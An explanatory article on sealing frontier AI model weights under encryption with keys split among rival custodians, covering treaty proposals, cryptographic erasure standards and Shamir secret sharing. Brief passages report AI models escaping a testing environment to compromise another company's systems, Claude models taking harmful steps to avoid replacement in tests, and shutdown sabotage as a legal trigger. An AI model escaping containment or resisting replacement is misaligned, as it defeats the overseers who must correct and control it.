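# Cryptographic erasure and split-key custody of frontier AI model weights

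## Why an agreement might lock weights away instead of deleting them

Split-key custody of AI model weights is a proposed way to keep a trained AI model while preventing any single government or company from running it. A supervised machine encrypts the model, and rival parties each hold one piece of the decryption key. If they later decide that the model should not exist, they destroy enough pieces that nobody can decrypt it again. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure, which means making encrypted data unrecoverable by destroying every copy of its key.

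If states agreed to limit how powerful an AI model may be, some existing models would already exceed the limit when the agreement took effect. A common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The agreement could let owners keep using the models above the limit, order them to delete the models, or preserve the models in a way that prevents any single party from using them. The third option is called sequestration, and split-key custody is one way to do it.

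### The file and its copies

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help, and can train it further.

A model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte (TB). At two bytes each, they take up 2 TB, and compressing them to half a byte each reduces the file to 0.5 TB. A pocket-sized drive can hold any of these files. Sending 1 TB (8 × 10^12 bits) over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

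Copying the file leaves no mark on the original and produces an identical copy, so an inspector who studies either one cannot tell how many others exist. Computers can log who read which file, but an administrator can usually switch the log off or edit it, and a log covers only the machine it runs on.

Destroying model weights is harder to verify than destroying the weapons covered by older arms treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington naval treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what the parties already own. The treaty obliged the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of capital ships and listed them by name, so it was possible to check whether each one had been scrapped. But a developer who deletes a weights file in front of an inspector proves only that one copy on one machine is gone.

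### Encryption in brief

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data, the plaintext, into data that looks like random noise, the ciphertext. In a symmetric cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. If W stands for the weights, k for the key and C for the ciphertext, then encryption is C = E_k(W) and decryption is W = D_k(C). AES, the standard symmetric cipher, takes keys of up to 256 bits. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for anyone to try them all.

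A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, while the ciphertext is about as large as the original file. For a 1 TB model, the key is about thirty billion times smaller than the weights it protects. This is the main attraction of the approach, because people can guard, divide or destroy 32 bytes in ways that would not work for a terabyte with backups in several buildings.

Public-key ciphers use a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key and encrypt with it, but only the private key can decrypt, and if the cipher is sound, no known computer can work out the private key from the public one. These ciphers are slow and suit only short messages, so practical systems encrypt the large file with a symmetric key, then encrypt that symmetric key with the public key.

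Split-key custody copies this pattern. A short secret key, called the file key, encrypts the weights, and a key pair, called the joint key, protects the file key. With this second layer, the machine doing the encrypting needs only the public half of the joint key, so none of the custodians' secrets ever has to enter the developer's building.

### The design from start to finish

In a hypothetical agreement, seven custodians (states, companies or international bodies) decide that any five of them together may open a model. Their quorum is five of seven, which is written in general as t of n.

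The seven custodians first generate a joint key together and publish its public half. The private half exists only as seven shares, one per custodian, and nobody ever assembles it. The developer then declares the weights of every model above the agreement's limit and loads them onto a machine that inspectors have examined. In a supervised step called sealing, the machine generates a new random file key, encrypts the weights with it, encrypts the file key with the joint public key, and outputs the encrypted weights and the encrypted file key. The inspectors then wipe the machine, including the memory that held the file key. Finally, the developer deletes every other copy of the weights it has. This deletion must be complete, because anyone with a remaining unencrypted copy could read the weights without a key.

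The parties can then keep copies of the encrypted file in ordinary storage in several countries. If fire or sabotage destroys one copy, the others remain, and a thief who steals the file without the key cannot read the weights.

If the parties later want to use the model, five custodians each apply their key share to the encrypted file key and combine the partial results. This recovers the file key without any of them revealing a share. They could do this inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a chip that lets others verify what code it runs and keeps data hidden from the machine's owner. People could then query the model without seeing its weights.

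If they want the model gone, they destroy n − t + 1 shares, which leaves t − 1, too few to recover the file key. In the example, destroying three leaves four, one short of the quorum. The sealed file then can't be opened, no matter how many copies exist or who has them, provided that every copy of those three shares is destroyed and no copy of the file key survives. This also means that any three custodians can permanently destroy the model against the wishes of the other four.

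### Reasons to keep the weights

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they let a technical body revise its limits in the meantime. If a limit rises, a sealed model can become lawful again, whereas a deleted one has to be trained from scratch, which can cost more than $100 million in computing alone. A government or company will also more readily give up the use of an asset than the asset itself. An owner who expects to get a model back has less reason to hide a copy, though this is an argument from incentives that nobody has tested.

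Locking weights away is reversible only if a quorum of key holders agrees to release them. If the agreement collapses in a dispute, a state that sealed its best model may need key shares held by the rivals it fell out with. If they refuse, the state has effectively lost its model, while any rival that cheated still has its own.

Another reason to keep the weights is safety research. Researchers cannot examine a deleted model, and the models above the limit are the ones whose behaviour most needs explaining. Scher and colleagues give one possible condition for lifting their restrictions: years of success in alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. This strengthens the case for keeping such a system to study, but it also means that unlocking it could be dangerous.

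Investigators also have an interest in keeping the weights. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records of what the system did. Failure to comply could cost up to $20 million a day.

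Preserving the weights is meant to help investigators determine what happened in an incident, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Telemetry records what a model did once, but with the weights an investigator can put the model back in the same situation and see whether it does the same thing again.

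The bill's narrow duty begins only with an emergency order, and incidents during structured testing do not count. It is unclear how that exclusion would apply to the case in the headline, where two OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill also sets no period for keeping the weights and does not require encryption, so a company could comply by leaving a readable file on its own servers. In August 2026, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill that year, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) reported.

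In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that the models have morally significant interests. It also cited safety, because its Claude models had taken harmful steps to avoid replacement in some test scenarios. An order to delete the weights would force Anthropic to break this promise, while sealing them would arguably let it keep the promise, at least until the custodians destroyed their shares.

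### The case for deletion

American legislators have also proposed the opposite course. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for AI. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency's tasks would include to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The summary does not mention weights or specify whether destruction means deleting files, dismantling machines or something else, so it is unclear whether destroying a key would count. In less extreme cases, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. In practice, this means altering the weights, which leaves open what would happen to the unaltered version.

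Destruction could apply to more systems than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The summary's definition covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A separate pause on development would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

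Whatever happens to the bill, there is a serious argument for destroying the weights, because deletion leaves nothing at the storage site to steal. Anyone who obtains a sealed model's ciphertext and a quorum of key shares can recover the whole model. It would be valuable enough to justify an intelligence service spending years trying to get them through burglary, bribery or a flaw in the custodians' computers.

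Keeping sealed weights also makes breakout faster. Breakout is the arms-control term for a dash to a forbidden capability before others can react. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They instead leave the chips in place under monitoring and accept a shorter warning. Sealed weights shorten the warning further because they remove the need to train a frontier model, which takes months on a very large cluster. Decrypting a 1 TB file at one gigabyte per second takes about seventeen minutes, and running the model needs far fewer chips than training it did, so five custodians who defected together could be using the model the same day.

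How long deletion delays the return of a model's capabilities depends on what else the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train and the agreement bans training above 10^24. If research continued at the historical pace, matching the deleted model would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10^23 after three, which is within the limit. Deletion would then cause a delay of between two and three years. If the agreement also halted research into better methods, as the one Scher and colleagues propose would, recreating the model would continue to take a lot of compute and the delay would be much longer. The case against keeping any weights is therefore stronger under a stricter agreement.

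Neither deleting weights nor sealing them stops a developer from keeping a secret copy, and neither can recall weights that a developer has already published. The two rules differ only in what happens to the copies that honest parties hand over. The arguments for keeping those copies look good for a valuable model that is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands. They look much weaker for a model that might do catastrophic harm whenever anyone runs it, because the research that would justify keeping it could itself cause that harm.

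### Where treaty proposals stand

The most detailed draft of an international agreement lets people keep running existing models, even those trained with more compute than it allows for new models, and does not require the models to be deleted or sealed. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with present methods as likely to cause human extinction. The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. It treats any further training of a model from before the agreement as "post-training", with a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

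The draft assumes that the halt comes before anyone has trained a model that could cause catastrophe just by running. Scher and colleagues write that if such a model already existed, governance would have to control its use as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than theirs. They wrote this in November 2025, eight months before the news that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. A negotiator today could not take the assumption for granted.

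*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has fifteen articles, and none of them orders the deletion or sealing of existing weights. Its rules for hardware are much more explicit. Parties may destroy AI chips only under supervision and by approved methods, and the destruction must then be certified. A state that withdraws must help to certify that it will be unable to deploy dangerous AI systems, and must give up or disable its chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Weights could arguably be such an asset, but the example in the text is chip-making equipment. The draft could also add to the number of copies of weights, since the international agency may ask for checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, from the training runs it monitors.

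*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a project in which a group of mostly Western states builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This is meant to address the risk that the United States, with 52% of the votes and half of the data centres, might seize the project once it succeeded.

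Forethought's scheme is meant for a model that its owners intend to use. It does not cover models that an agreement has forbidden, include sealing under inspection, or mention destroying a key. No published treaty text is known to specify the whole design, which combines ideas from several sources. The division among states has a precedent in Forethought's note, while the ciphers and the erasure of data by destroying keys come from established cryptographic practice. Extending these ideas to rival powers holding a forbidden model under joint lock is an extrapolation that no government has proposed.

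## Destroying a key in place of deleting the data

In the mid-1990s, a user who deleted a file from a shared computer usually left copies of it on backup tapes. A site might keep years of monthly tapes, some of them off the premises, and an operator wiping the file from all of them could easily miss one. Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, showed how to make the file unreadable on every tape without mounting any of them. Their program encrypted each file with its own random key before writing it to tape, and only the operating system held the key. To delete a file, the system erased its key. *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (2023) credits Boneh and Lipton with the first deletion method based on cryptography.

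Users chose how long each key lasted. Someone drafting a document could have the system issue a new key every month and keep the last twelve expired ones. Each month, copies that had passed a year old would then become unreadable without anyone handling the tapes.

The hard part was managing the keys. The system kept them all in one key-file, and losing that file in a disk crash would have made every tape useless, so the key-file had to be backed up to tape too. But a readable key-file on an old tape would still hold keys that users had since deleted. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypted the key-file under a master key, made a new master key at every backup and erased the old one. A deletion became final only at the next backup, so within 24 hours at a site that backed up daily.

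The master key itself still had to be stored, and its old versions destroyed. An operator could write it on paper and destroy the previous copy. Or a remote server could publish a new public key each day and delete all but its latest private key. The site would encrypt its master key with the day's public key and store the result on the tape. To avoid depending on a single server, Boneh and Lipton suggested dividing the job among l servers so that any k of them could recover the master key. Then k − 1 dishonest servers could not recover an old key, and l − k servers could crash without preventing recovery of the current one.

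This is the quorum of split-key custody, with t in place of k and n in place of l. But Boneh and Lipton's servers destroyed old keys every day by default, whereas the custodians of a sealed model would keep their shares until somebody decided otherwise. An agreement could make destruction the default by re-encrypting the file key under a new joint key each year and destroying the old shares. If the custodians failed to agree one year, the model would be lost.

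In October 1996 a contributor to the cypherpunks mailing list proposed that internet providers destroy keys instead of deleting data. Tim May, one of the list's founders, replied that keys are data too, so the method only moves the problem from one set of data to another. May also bet that many providers would keep backups of the disk that held the keys, according to a message in the same thread, *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996).

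May's objection was right and still applies. Perlman's *File System Design with Assured Delete* describes the same problem. Protecting data against disaster takes many copies in many places, and each copy makes reliable deletion harder. Perlman's solution was to hand the short-lived keys to an outside party, the "ephemerizer", that needs very little trust. Destroying a key in place of the data does leave something much smaller to keep track of, since a key is far smaller than the data it protects.

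### From a terabyte to 32 bytes

For a model whose weights fill 1 TB, the procedure has four steps.

1. A machine draws 256 random bits, or 32 bytes. This is the file key, k.
2. The machine encrypts the weights W into C = E_k(W) before it writes anything to permanent storage.
3. It encrypts the file key under a second key K, which gives w = E_K(k), and erases k from its memory. Engineers call this step key wrapping, and K the wrapping key.
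4. When the time comes to erase the model, everyone who holds a copy of K destroys it.

After K is destroyed, the encrypted weights C and the wrapped key w still exist, perhaps on hundreds of disks. Decrypting the weights requires k, but the only remaining copy of k is encrypted in w, which can't be decrypted without K. If K is also a 256-bit key, destroying its 32 bytes makes a terabyte of weights unreadable. In split-key custody, the joint key pair takes the place of K.

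Overwriting the weights would take longer than destroying a key and might not work. A solid-state drive spreads its writes across its memory cells to even out wear, so it often leaves the old data in place and writes the new data elsewhere. It also has spare cells that the user cannot address. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025), which proposes a rival erasure tool, puts the share of data that can survive overwriting on such drives at 4% to 75%. For a 1 TB weight file, that is 40 to 750 GB.

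If a custodian leaves the agreement, the second key lets the others wrap the same file key under a new joint key without decrypting and re-encrypting a terabyte of data. But the old wrapped copy, E_K1(k), may still exist on disks around the world, and anyone who has it and the old key K1 can recover k, even after the custodians destroy the new key K2. The custodians therefore have to destroy each old joint key when they replace it, as Boneh and Lipton's system did with each old master key.

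Anyone who saved k itself, during sealing or a later authorised use, does not need to unwrap it. Re-encrypting the weights under a new file key would not help, because the old k would still decrypt copies of the old ciphertext.

Custodians who want to destroy one model and keep another also need a separate joint key for each model. If ten models had their file keys wrapped under one joint key, destroying that key's shares would erase all ten. Diesburg (2016) notes in *Ghosts of Deletions Past* that deleting an encrypted disk's only key likewise makes every file on the disk useless.

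For a series of models, the holder can store only one key at a time by using a method that Boneh and Lipton credit to Steven Bellovin. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The first model gets the key k_1, the next gets k_2 = f(k_1), then k_3 = f(k_2), and so on, so the holder can compute every later key from k_1. Replacing k_1 with k_2 erases the first model and leaves the later ones readable. Models can be erased only from oldest to newest, and a thief who copied k_1 before it was replaced can still decrypt the whole series.

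Diesburg also doubts that encryption amounts to deletion, because the data stay on the disk and someone may guess the password behind the key or force the owner to reveal the key. Coercion is no longer a danger once nobody has the key, which is why Boneh and Lipton hid their keys even from the files' owners. The objection still holds in part, because anyone who keeps the ciphertext can go on attacking it for as long as they like.

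### The weaker of key and algorithm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the American government's guide to clearing data off storage devices, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The current edition (NIST, 2025), Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-88, came out on 26 September 2025. It replaced a 2014 edition and gathered the advice on cryptographic erasure into its own section. The detailed rules quoted here come from the July 2025 draft (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which NIST withdrew when the final edition appeared, so anyone drafting an agreement should take the wording from the final text.

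Under the draft's central rule, the effort needed to read the data without the key is the lesser of two strengths: that of the key, and that of the algorithm together with its mode of operation, which is the way it processes a long file. Engineers measure strength in bits, and s bits means roughly 2^s operations to break. The draft also asks for wrapping of matching strength, so for a sealed model the rule becomes

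strength of erasure = min(strength of k, strength of the cipher, strength of the wrapping).

A 256-bit key is beyond guessing only if it is truly random. A faulty random number generator might produce only 2^40 different keys. Each would still be 32 bytes long and look random, but an attacker who knew of the fault could try them all in 18 minutes at a billion keys per second. The draft therefore covers the quality of the random numbers as well as the length of the key.

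The algorithm can also be the weak part. Boneh and Lipton wanted an especially strong cipher because tapes last for years, so they suggested applying triple DES, a standard cipher of the time, twice to get a 224-bit key. But that key provides at most about 113 bits of strength. An attacker who knows a piece of the plaintext can encrypt it under every possible first half of the key, decrypt the matching ciphertext under every possible second half, and look for a result that appears in both lists. This takes about 2 × 2^112 = 2^113 operations, plus an enormous amount of memory.

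If an agreement uses an older public-key cipher to wrap an AES-256 file key, the wrapping limits the security of the whole arrangement. NIST rates a 2048-bit RSA key at about 112 bits of security, so wrapping the file key with one would reduce the arrangement to that level. The final guide requires at least 128 bits, according to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software. The guide also warns that quantum computers may make cryptographic erasure inadequate for data that stay sensitive for a long time, according to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, written for Blancco, another erasure company.

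Most self-encrypting drives use an encryption mode called XTS-AES. Encrypting a lot of data under one key makes the key easier to attack, so the 2025 revision of the XTS-AES standard recommends at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 TB) per key and forbids more than 256 tebibytes (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026, *The Storage Security Shake-Up*). A 1 TB model fits within the recommendation. The same model stored at two bytes per weight would need two file keys, which adds another 32 bytes to guard.

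### When NIST accepts the method

The draft rules out cryptographic erasure if the device stored sensitive data before someone turned on encryption, unless they cleared the device first. It also rules it out if nobody knows whether this happened. Most existing frontier models would fail this test because developers save unencrypted copies of the weights throughout training.

The draft gives five conditions under which an organisation should consider the method. The developer and custodians of a sealed model would have to do a good deal to meet them.

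| Condition in the draft | What it would require for a sealed model |
|---|---|
| All of the data went into storage already encrypted, virtual copies included | The developer never stored readable weights, or has cleared every device that held them |
| The key's location is known, and the user can clear it | Each custodian can list every device that has ever held its share |
| The user clears every copy of the keys | Custodians also destroy backups of their shares, and no copy of the file key remains from sealing or later use |
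| The user can clear the wrapping keys | Enough custodians will destroy their shares when the agreement requires it |
| The user can identify and run the device's erase command | The custodians' hardware has a documented command for destroying a share |

Where these conditions hold, NIST's draft classes the method as a "purge" technique, meaning that it should defeat the best laboratory methods of recovering data, which a hostile state may have. A drive can usually carry it out in a fraction of a second. For cloud storage, where the customer has no access to the physical disks, it may be the only option.

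A key kept outside the device, in backup or in escrow (left with someone else for safekeeping), could later unlock the data. The draft therefore advises against trusting cryptographic erasure if anyone has backed up or escrowed the device's contents or keys, unless the organisation is highly confident about where the outside keys were and how their holders managed them. According to NIST, the final edition clarifies when outside keys are potentially acceptable. BitRaser's summary of IEEE 2883.1, a companion industry standard, similarly says that erasing the key is not enough on its own if copies are in escrow or backup, and that the owner may have to physically destroy the storage device.

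In split-key custody, every share is kept outside the storage device by design, and some holders may want to keep theirs. By the draft's reasoning, nobody should trust the erasure without good evidence of what happened to each share. The usual remedy is to physically destroy the storage devices as well, but that requires finding every copy of the ciphertext, and the main advantage of cryptographic erasure is avoiding that search.

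The guide's typical user is also an agency that wants to erase its own data before a drive leaves the building, and the opponent is whoever gets the drive next. In split-key custody under an arms agreement, the opponent may be the custodian doing the erasing. A certificate signed by the person who ran the erase command is reasonable evidence within one organisation, but it would be weak evidence between rival states.

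Even an honest custodian could wrongly believe a key was erased, because a drive may report success despite a failure. In the draft's sample statement from a drive maker, a drive that finds a defect where a key is stored tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. Destroying the device afterwards is sensible, but the draft advises against shredding or pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern chip can hold a lot of data. A key share of a few dozen bytes would easily fit in a surviving fragment, so melting or burning is safer.

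### Drives that did not protect their keys

Millions of computers contain self-encrypting drives, which use this method. A chip in the drive encrypts all data before it is stored, and replacing the key makes the stored data unreadable. Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, examined how well such drives protected their keys by extracting and reverse-engineering the firmware, the software built into the drive. In November 2018 they announced flaws in seven models from Crucial and Samsung. Their full study, *Self-Encrypting Deception*, followed in 2019.

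Some drives did not use the owner's password to encrypt the disk key. The firmware checked the password and, if it matched, used a key it could already access. Meijer and van Gastel altered the firmware so that the check always passed, and could then read the disk without knowing any secret or breaking AES.

Samsung's 840 EVO had a different fault that is more worrying for cryptographic erasure. When an owner set a password, the drive wrote a newly protected copy of the key. But it stored keys in memory that spread writes across different cells, so the earlier, unprotected copy could remain in another cell.

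Both faults could reappear among custodians. If a server holds the complete joint private key and releases it when five custodians click "approve", whoever controls the server's software can skip the approvals, just as the altered firmware skipped the password. Preventing this requires a scheme in which decryption cannot be computed without the shares. The 840 EVO's fault could recur whenever a custodian moves a share to new hardware or changes the password that protects it, because an old copy may remain on the device. Custodians could avoid this by never writing a share to ordinary flash memory.

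Practice has improved since then. In 2019 Microsoft changed BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, so that it no longer relied by default on drives' own encryption. Suhler (2024), an engineer at the drive maker KIOXIA, describes newer drives that receive their keys from the host computer and hold them only in volatile memory, so switching off the power erases them. But the host must then keep the keys somewhere else, and May's objection applies there.

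Hardware makers are also moving towards features that custodians could use. Chandramouli and colleagues list a specification that lets several outside keys jointly control access to a drive and its erasure, and another that erases keys with fuses, which are tiny circuits that a chip can burn out but never restore. But they still list what counts as "proof" of sanitization as an open question.

### Key shares that outlived their expiry

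In 2009 Roxana Geambasu and colleagues at the University of Washington presented Vanish, a system for self-destructing messages. It is a close precedent for split-key custody because it divided a key among many holders and relied on them to discard their shares. Vanish encrypted a message with a random key, split the key into shares, and scattered them over Vuze, a file-sharing network of about a million computers that discarded stored entries after roughly eight hours. Once enough shares had expired, nobody, including the sender, could read the message, and users did not have to trust a company or server operator to delete anything.

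Scott Wolchok and colleagues broke Vanish within months. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010), they joined the network under many false identities, a technique known as a Sybil attack, and saved entries from across the network before they expired. An attacker who later obtained an old Vanish message could look up its key shares in this archive. The method recovered the keys to more than 99% of messages, at about a hundredth of the cost that Vanish's designers had estimated.

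The ordinary computers on the network had deleted their entries on time, but this did not protect the messages because the attackers already had copies. The attackers did not need to know in advance which messages would matter. An intelligence service could collect the key shares for a sealed model in the same way, stealing one this year and another in three years' time until it had the five it needed. If the custodians then destroyed the key, the service would still have a copy.

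In other respects, custody among states is easier to defend than Vanish was. Anyone could join Vuze, whereas an agreement would name its seven custodians, so an attacker could not add more. The equivalent risk is that the custodians may not be as independent as they look. If five of them kept their shares with the same cloud company, that company would have enough shares to reconstruct the key.

Vanish also suggests destroying more shares than the minimum. Suppose each custodian in the five-of-seven example keeps its share on three devices, and each attempt to destroy a copy has a 1% chance of failing unnoticed. If three custodians destroy their shares, they must destroy all nine copies, because one surviving copy and the other four custodians' shares would make a quorum. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6%.

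If all seven custodians destroy their shares, recovery requires surviving copies from five of them. Each share survives with probability 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%, and the chance that at least five survive is roughly one in two million. These figures assume that failures are accidental and independent. If all seven custodians bought the same faulty device, they could all fail together. The calculation also excludes the possibility that a custodian deliberately kept a copy.

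## Dividing the key so that no party can open the file alone

Cutting a key into pieces is a bad way to divide it. If five custodians each held a fifth of a 256-bit key, any four who joined their pieces would be missing only about 51 bits. A computer trying a billion keys per second could test every possibility for those bits in about 26 days.

Splitting the key into numbers that add up to it works better. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes this method for two people. To split a key s smaller than some large number N, a computer gives the first custodian a random number r below N and the second s − r, adding N if the result is negative. Each number alone is compatible with every possible key, so neither custodian learns anything about the key. The method also works with more custodians, but all of them must take part, and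 if one loses their number, the key is permanently lost.

Ordinary padlocks can be arranged so that a cabinet opens even if a key holder is absent, but this takes many locks and keys. A textbook puzzle asks how eleven scientists can lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it and no five can. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock. Two different groups can't lack the same key, because together they have at least six members, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Seven custodians with a quorum of five would need 35 locks and 15 keys each.

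Adi Shamir, then at MIT, began his short 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* with this puzzle and used algebra instead of locks to solve it. In his scheme, each custodian needs only one number, no longer than the secret itself. G.R. Blakley independently found a method based on geometry the same year.

### Five shares of the number 42

Two points determine a straight line, and three points with different x-values determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx². In general, t points determine a polynomial whose highest power is x^(t−1), while t − 1 points leave it open. Shamir's scheme hides the secret as the value of such a polynomial at x = 0 and gives each custodian one other point on it:

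f(x) = s + a_1·x + a_2·x² + … + a_(t−1)·x^(t−1) (mod p)

Here s is the secret, which in split-key custody is the private half of the joint key. The numbers a_1, a_2 and so on are random. The prime p is larger than both s and the number of custodians, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Custodian i receives f(i).

Suppose five custodians want a quorum of three. They use the prime 97, the secret is 42, and the random numbers are 17 and 5, so f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

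| Custodian | Value of 42 + 17x + 5x² | Key share (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 138 | 41 |
| 4 | 190 | 93 |
| 5 | 252 | 58 |

To recover the secret, three custodians multiply each share by a number that depends only on who is taking part, then add the results. The multiplier for custodian i is the product of j / (j − i) over the other participants j. For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are

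- custodian 1: 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3
- custodian 2: 1/(1 − 2) × 3/(3 − 2) = −3
- custodian 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 2/(2 − 3) = 1

and the sum is 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 41 = −55. Adding 97 gives 42. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 would use the multipliers 10, −15 and 6. Their sum is 410 − 1,395 + 348 = −637, and adding 97 seven times again gives 42.

Suppose custodians 1 and 2 try to recover the secret without a third. From their shares, 64 and 96, they can work out that the secret equals the third custodian's share plus 1 (mod 97). But that share could be any of 97 numbers, and each gives a different secret: 41 would give 42, for example, and 9 would give 10. Because the computer drew 17 and 5 at random, all 97 possibilities are equally likely, so the two custodians know no more about the secret than someone who has no shares.

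Taking remainders is essential to keeping the secret hidden. If the computer had handed out plain whole numbers, custodians 1 and 2 could have worked out that the secret was 32 + 2a_2 and that a_1 was 32 − 3a_2. If they also knew that neither random number was negative, they could have limited a_2 to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, leaving eleven candidates for the secret, all even.

A real key needs a prime with about as many bits as the key, so each share of a 256-bit private key takes up about 32 bytes. No amount of computing power lets a group work out the key from t − 1 shares, because those shares do not rule out any possible key. The encryption protecting the weights and the file key has no such guarantee, and an attacker who breaks it does not need any shares.

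Shamir's original scheme also needs a dealer, someone who knows the secret and divides it. A dishonest dealer could keep a copy of the secret or make an extra share, so rival states would have to create their shares jointly.

### How many shares open the file and how many erase it

If a key is split into n shares and any t of them can rebuild it, opening the file takes t shares, and erasing the model means destroying n − t + 1, which leaves one too few to rebuild the key. For a given number of custodians, raising the quorum by one therefore means that opening takes one more share and erasing takes one fewer. With seven custodians and a quorum of four, it takes four custodians to open the file and four to erase the model. With a quorum of six, it takes six to open the file, but only two to erase the model.

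For protecting ordinary keys, Shamir recommended n = 2t − 1, so that erasing the key requires destroying as many shares as it takes to recover it. The owner can still recover the key after losing t − 1 shares, and a thief who steals that many learns nothing about it.

Custodians who can erase a model can also block its use by refusing to take part. Shamir counted this as an advantage for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", since a large enough minority could stop the majority. The drawback for sealed weights is that the scheme cannot give a minority the power to block use without also giving it the power to erase the model. Custodians can reverse a refusal, but erasure is permanent. An agreement could forbid them to destroy shares without a vote, but it would have to rely on penalties because the scheme itself cannot prevent destruction.

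When a custodian leaves, Shamir counts its share as deleted only once even that custodian can no longer access it. A new custodian can receive a new point on the same polynomial without changing anyone else's share, which raises n but not t. If seven custodians with a quorum of five added three more this way, any five of the ten could still open the model. An attacker would have more candidates to bribe, and erasing the model would require destroying six shares instead of three. A group that expects to grow should raise its quorum and issue fresh shares whenever it admits members.

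The custodians can also issue fresh shares by replacing the polynomial with another that hides the same secret. In the small example, new random numbers 30 and 11 give the shares 83, 49, 37, 47 and 79, and the first three still lead to 42. A thief who had copied custodian 1's old share, 64, and later stole the new shares 49 and 37 would compute 82 instead of 42. Shamir recommended frequent changes for this reason, and they are a good defence against an intelligence service that steals one share this year and another three years later. But old shares still work with each other, so at every change enough custodians must destroy theirs to leave fewer than t of that generation.

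### Nine allies and a two-thirds rule

Forethought's international AGI project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip industry depends on them. If each founder held one key share, the project's two-thirds rule for decryption would require six of the nine shares, and destroying any four would erase the model.

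The Five Eyes countries would be one share short of opening the model by themselves, and the four chip countries could block them or destroy the model. It is unclear whether Forethought intended this, and the note does not discuss erasure.

The arrangement also gives the United States less power over the key than over major decisions. Those decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any of them with its 52%. But it would hold only one of the nine key shares. Any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights over American objections, even though all eight together have 15% of the votes. An American negotiator would probably ask for a veto over the key as well.

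These nine countries are also allies or close partners. Forethought encourages China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States would not accept that, and only founders would receive a part. Even if China received a tenth part, the other nine countries could open the model without it, since two-thirds of ten, rounded up, is seven. An agreement meant to bind rivals needs a rule about which custodians take part as well as how many.

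### Two rivals who cannot stand in for each other

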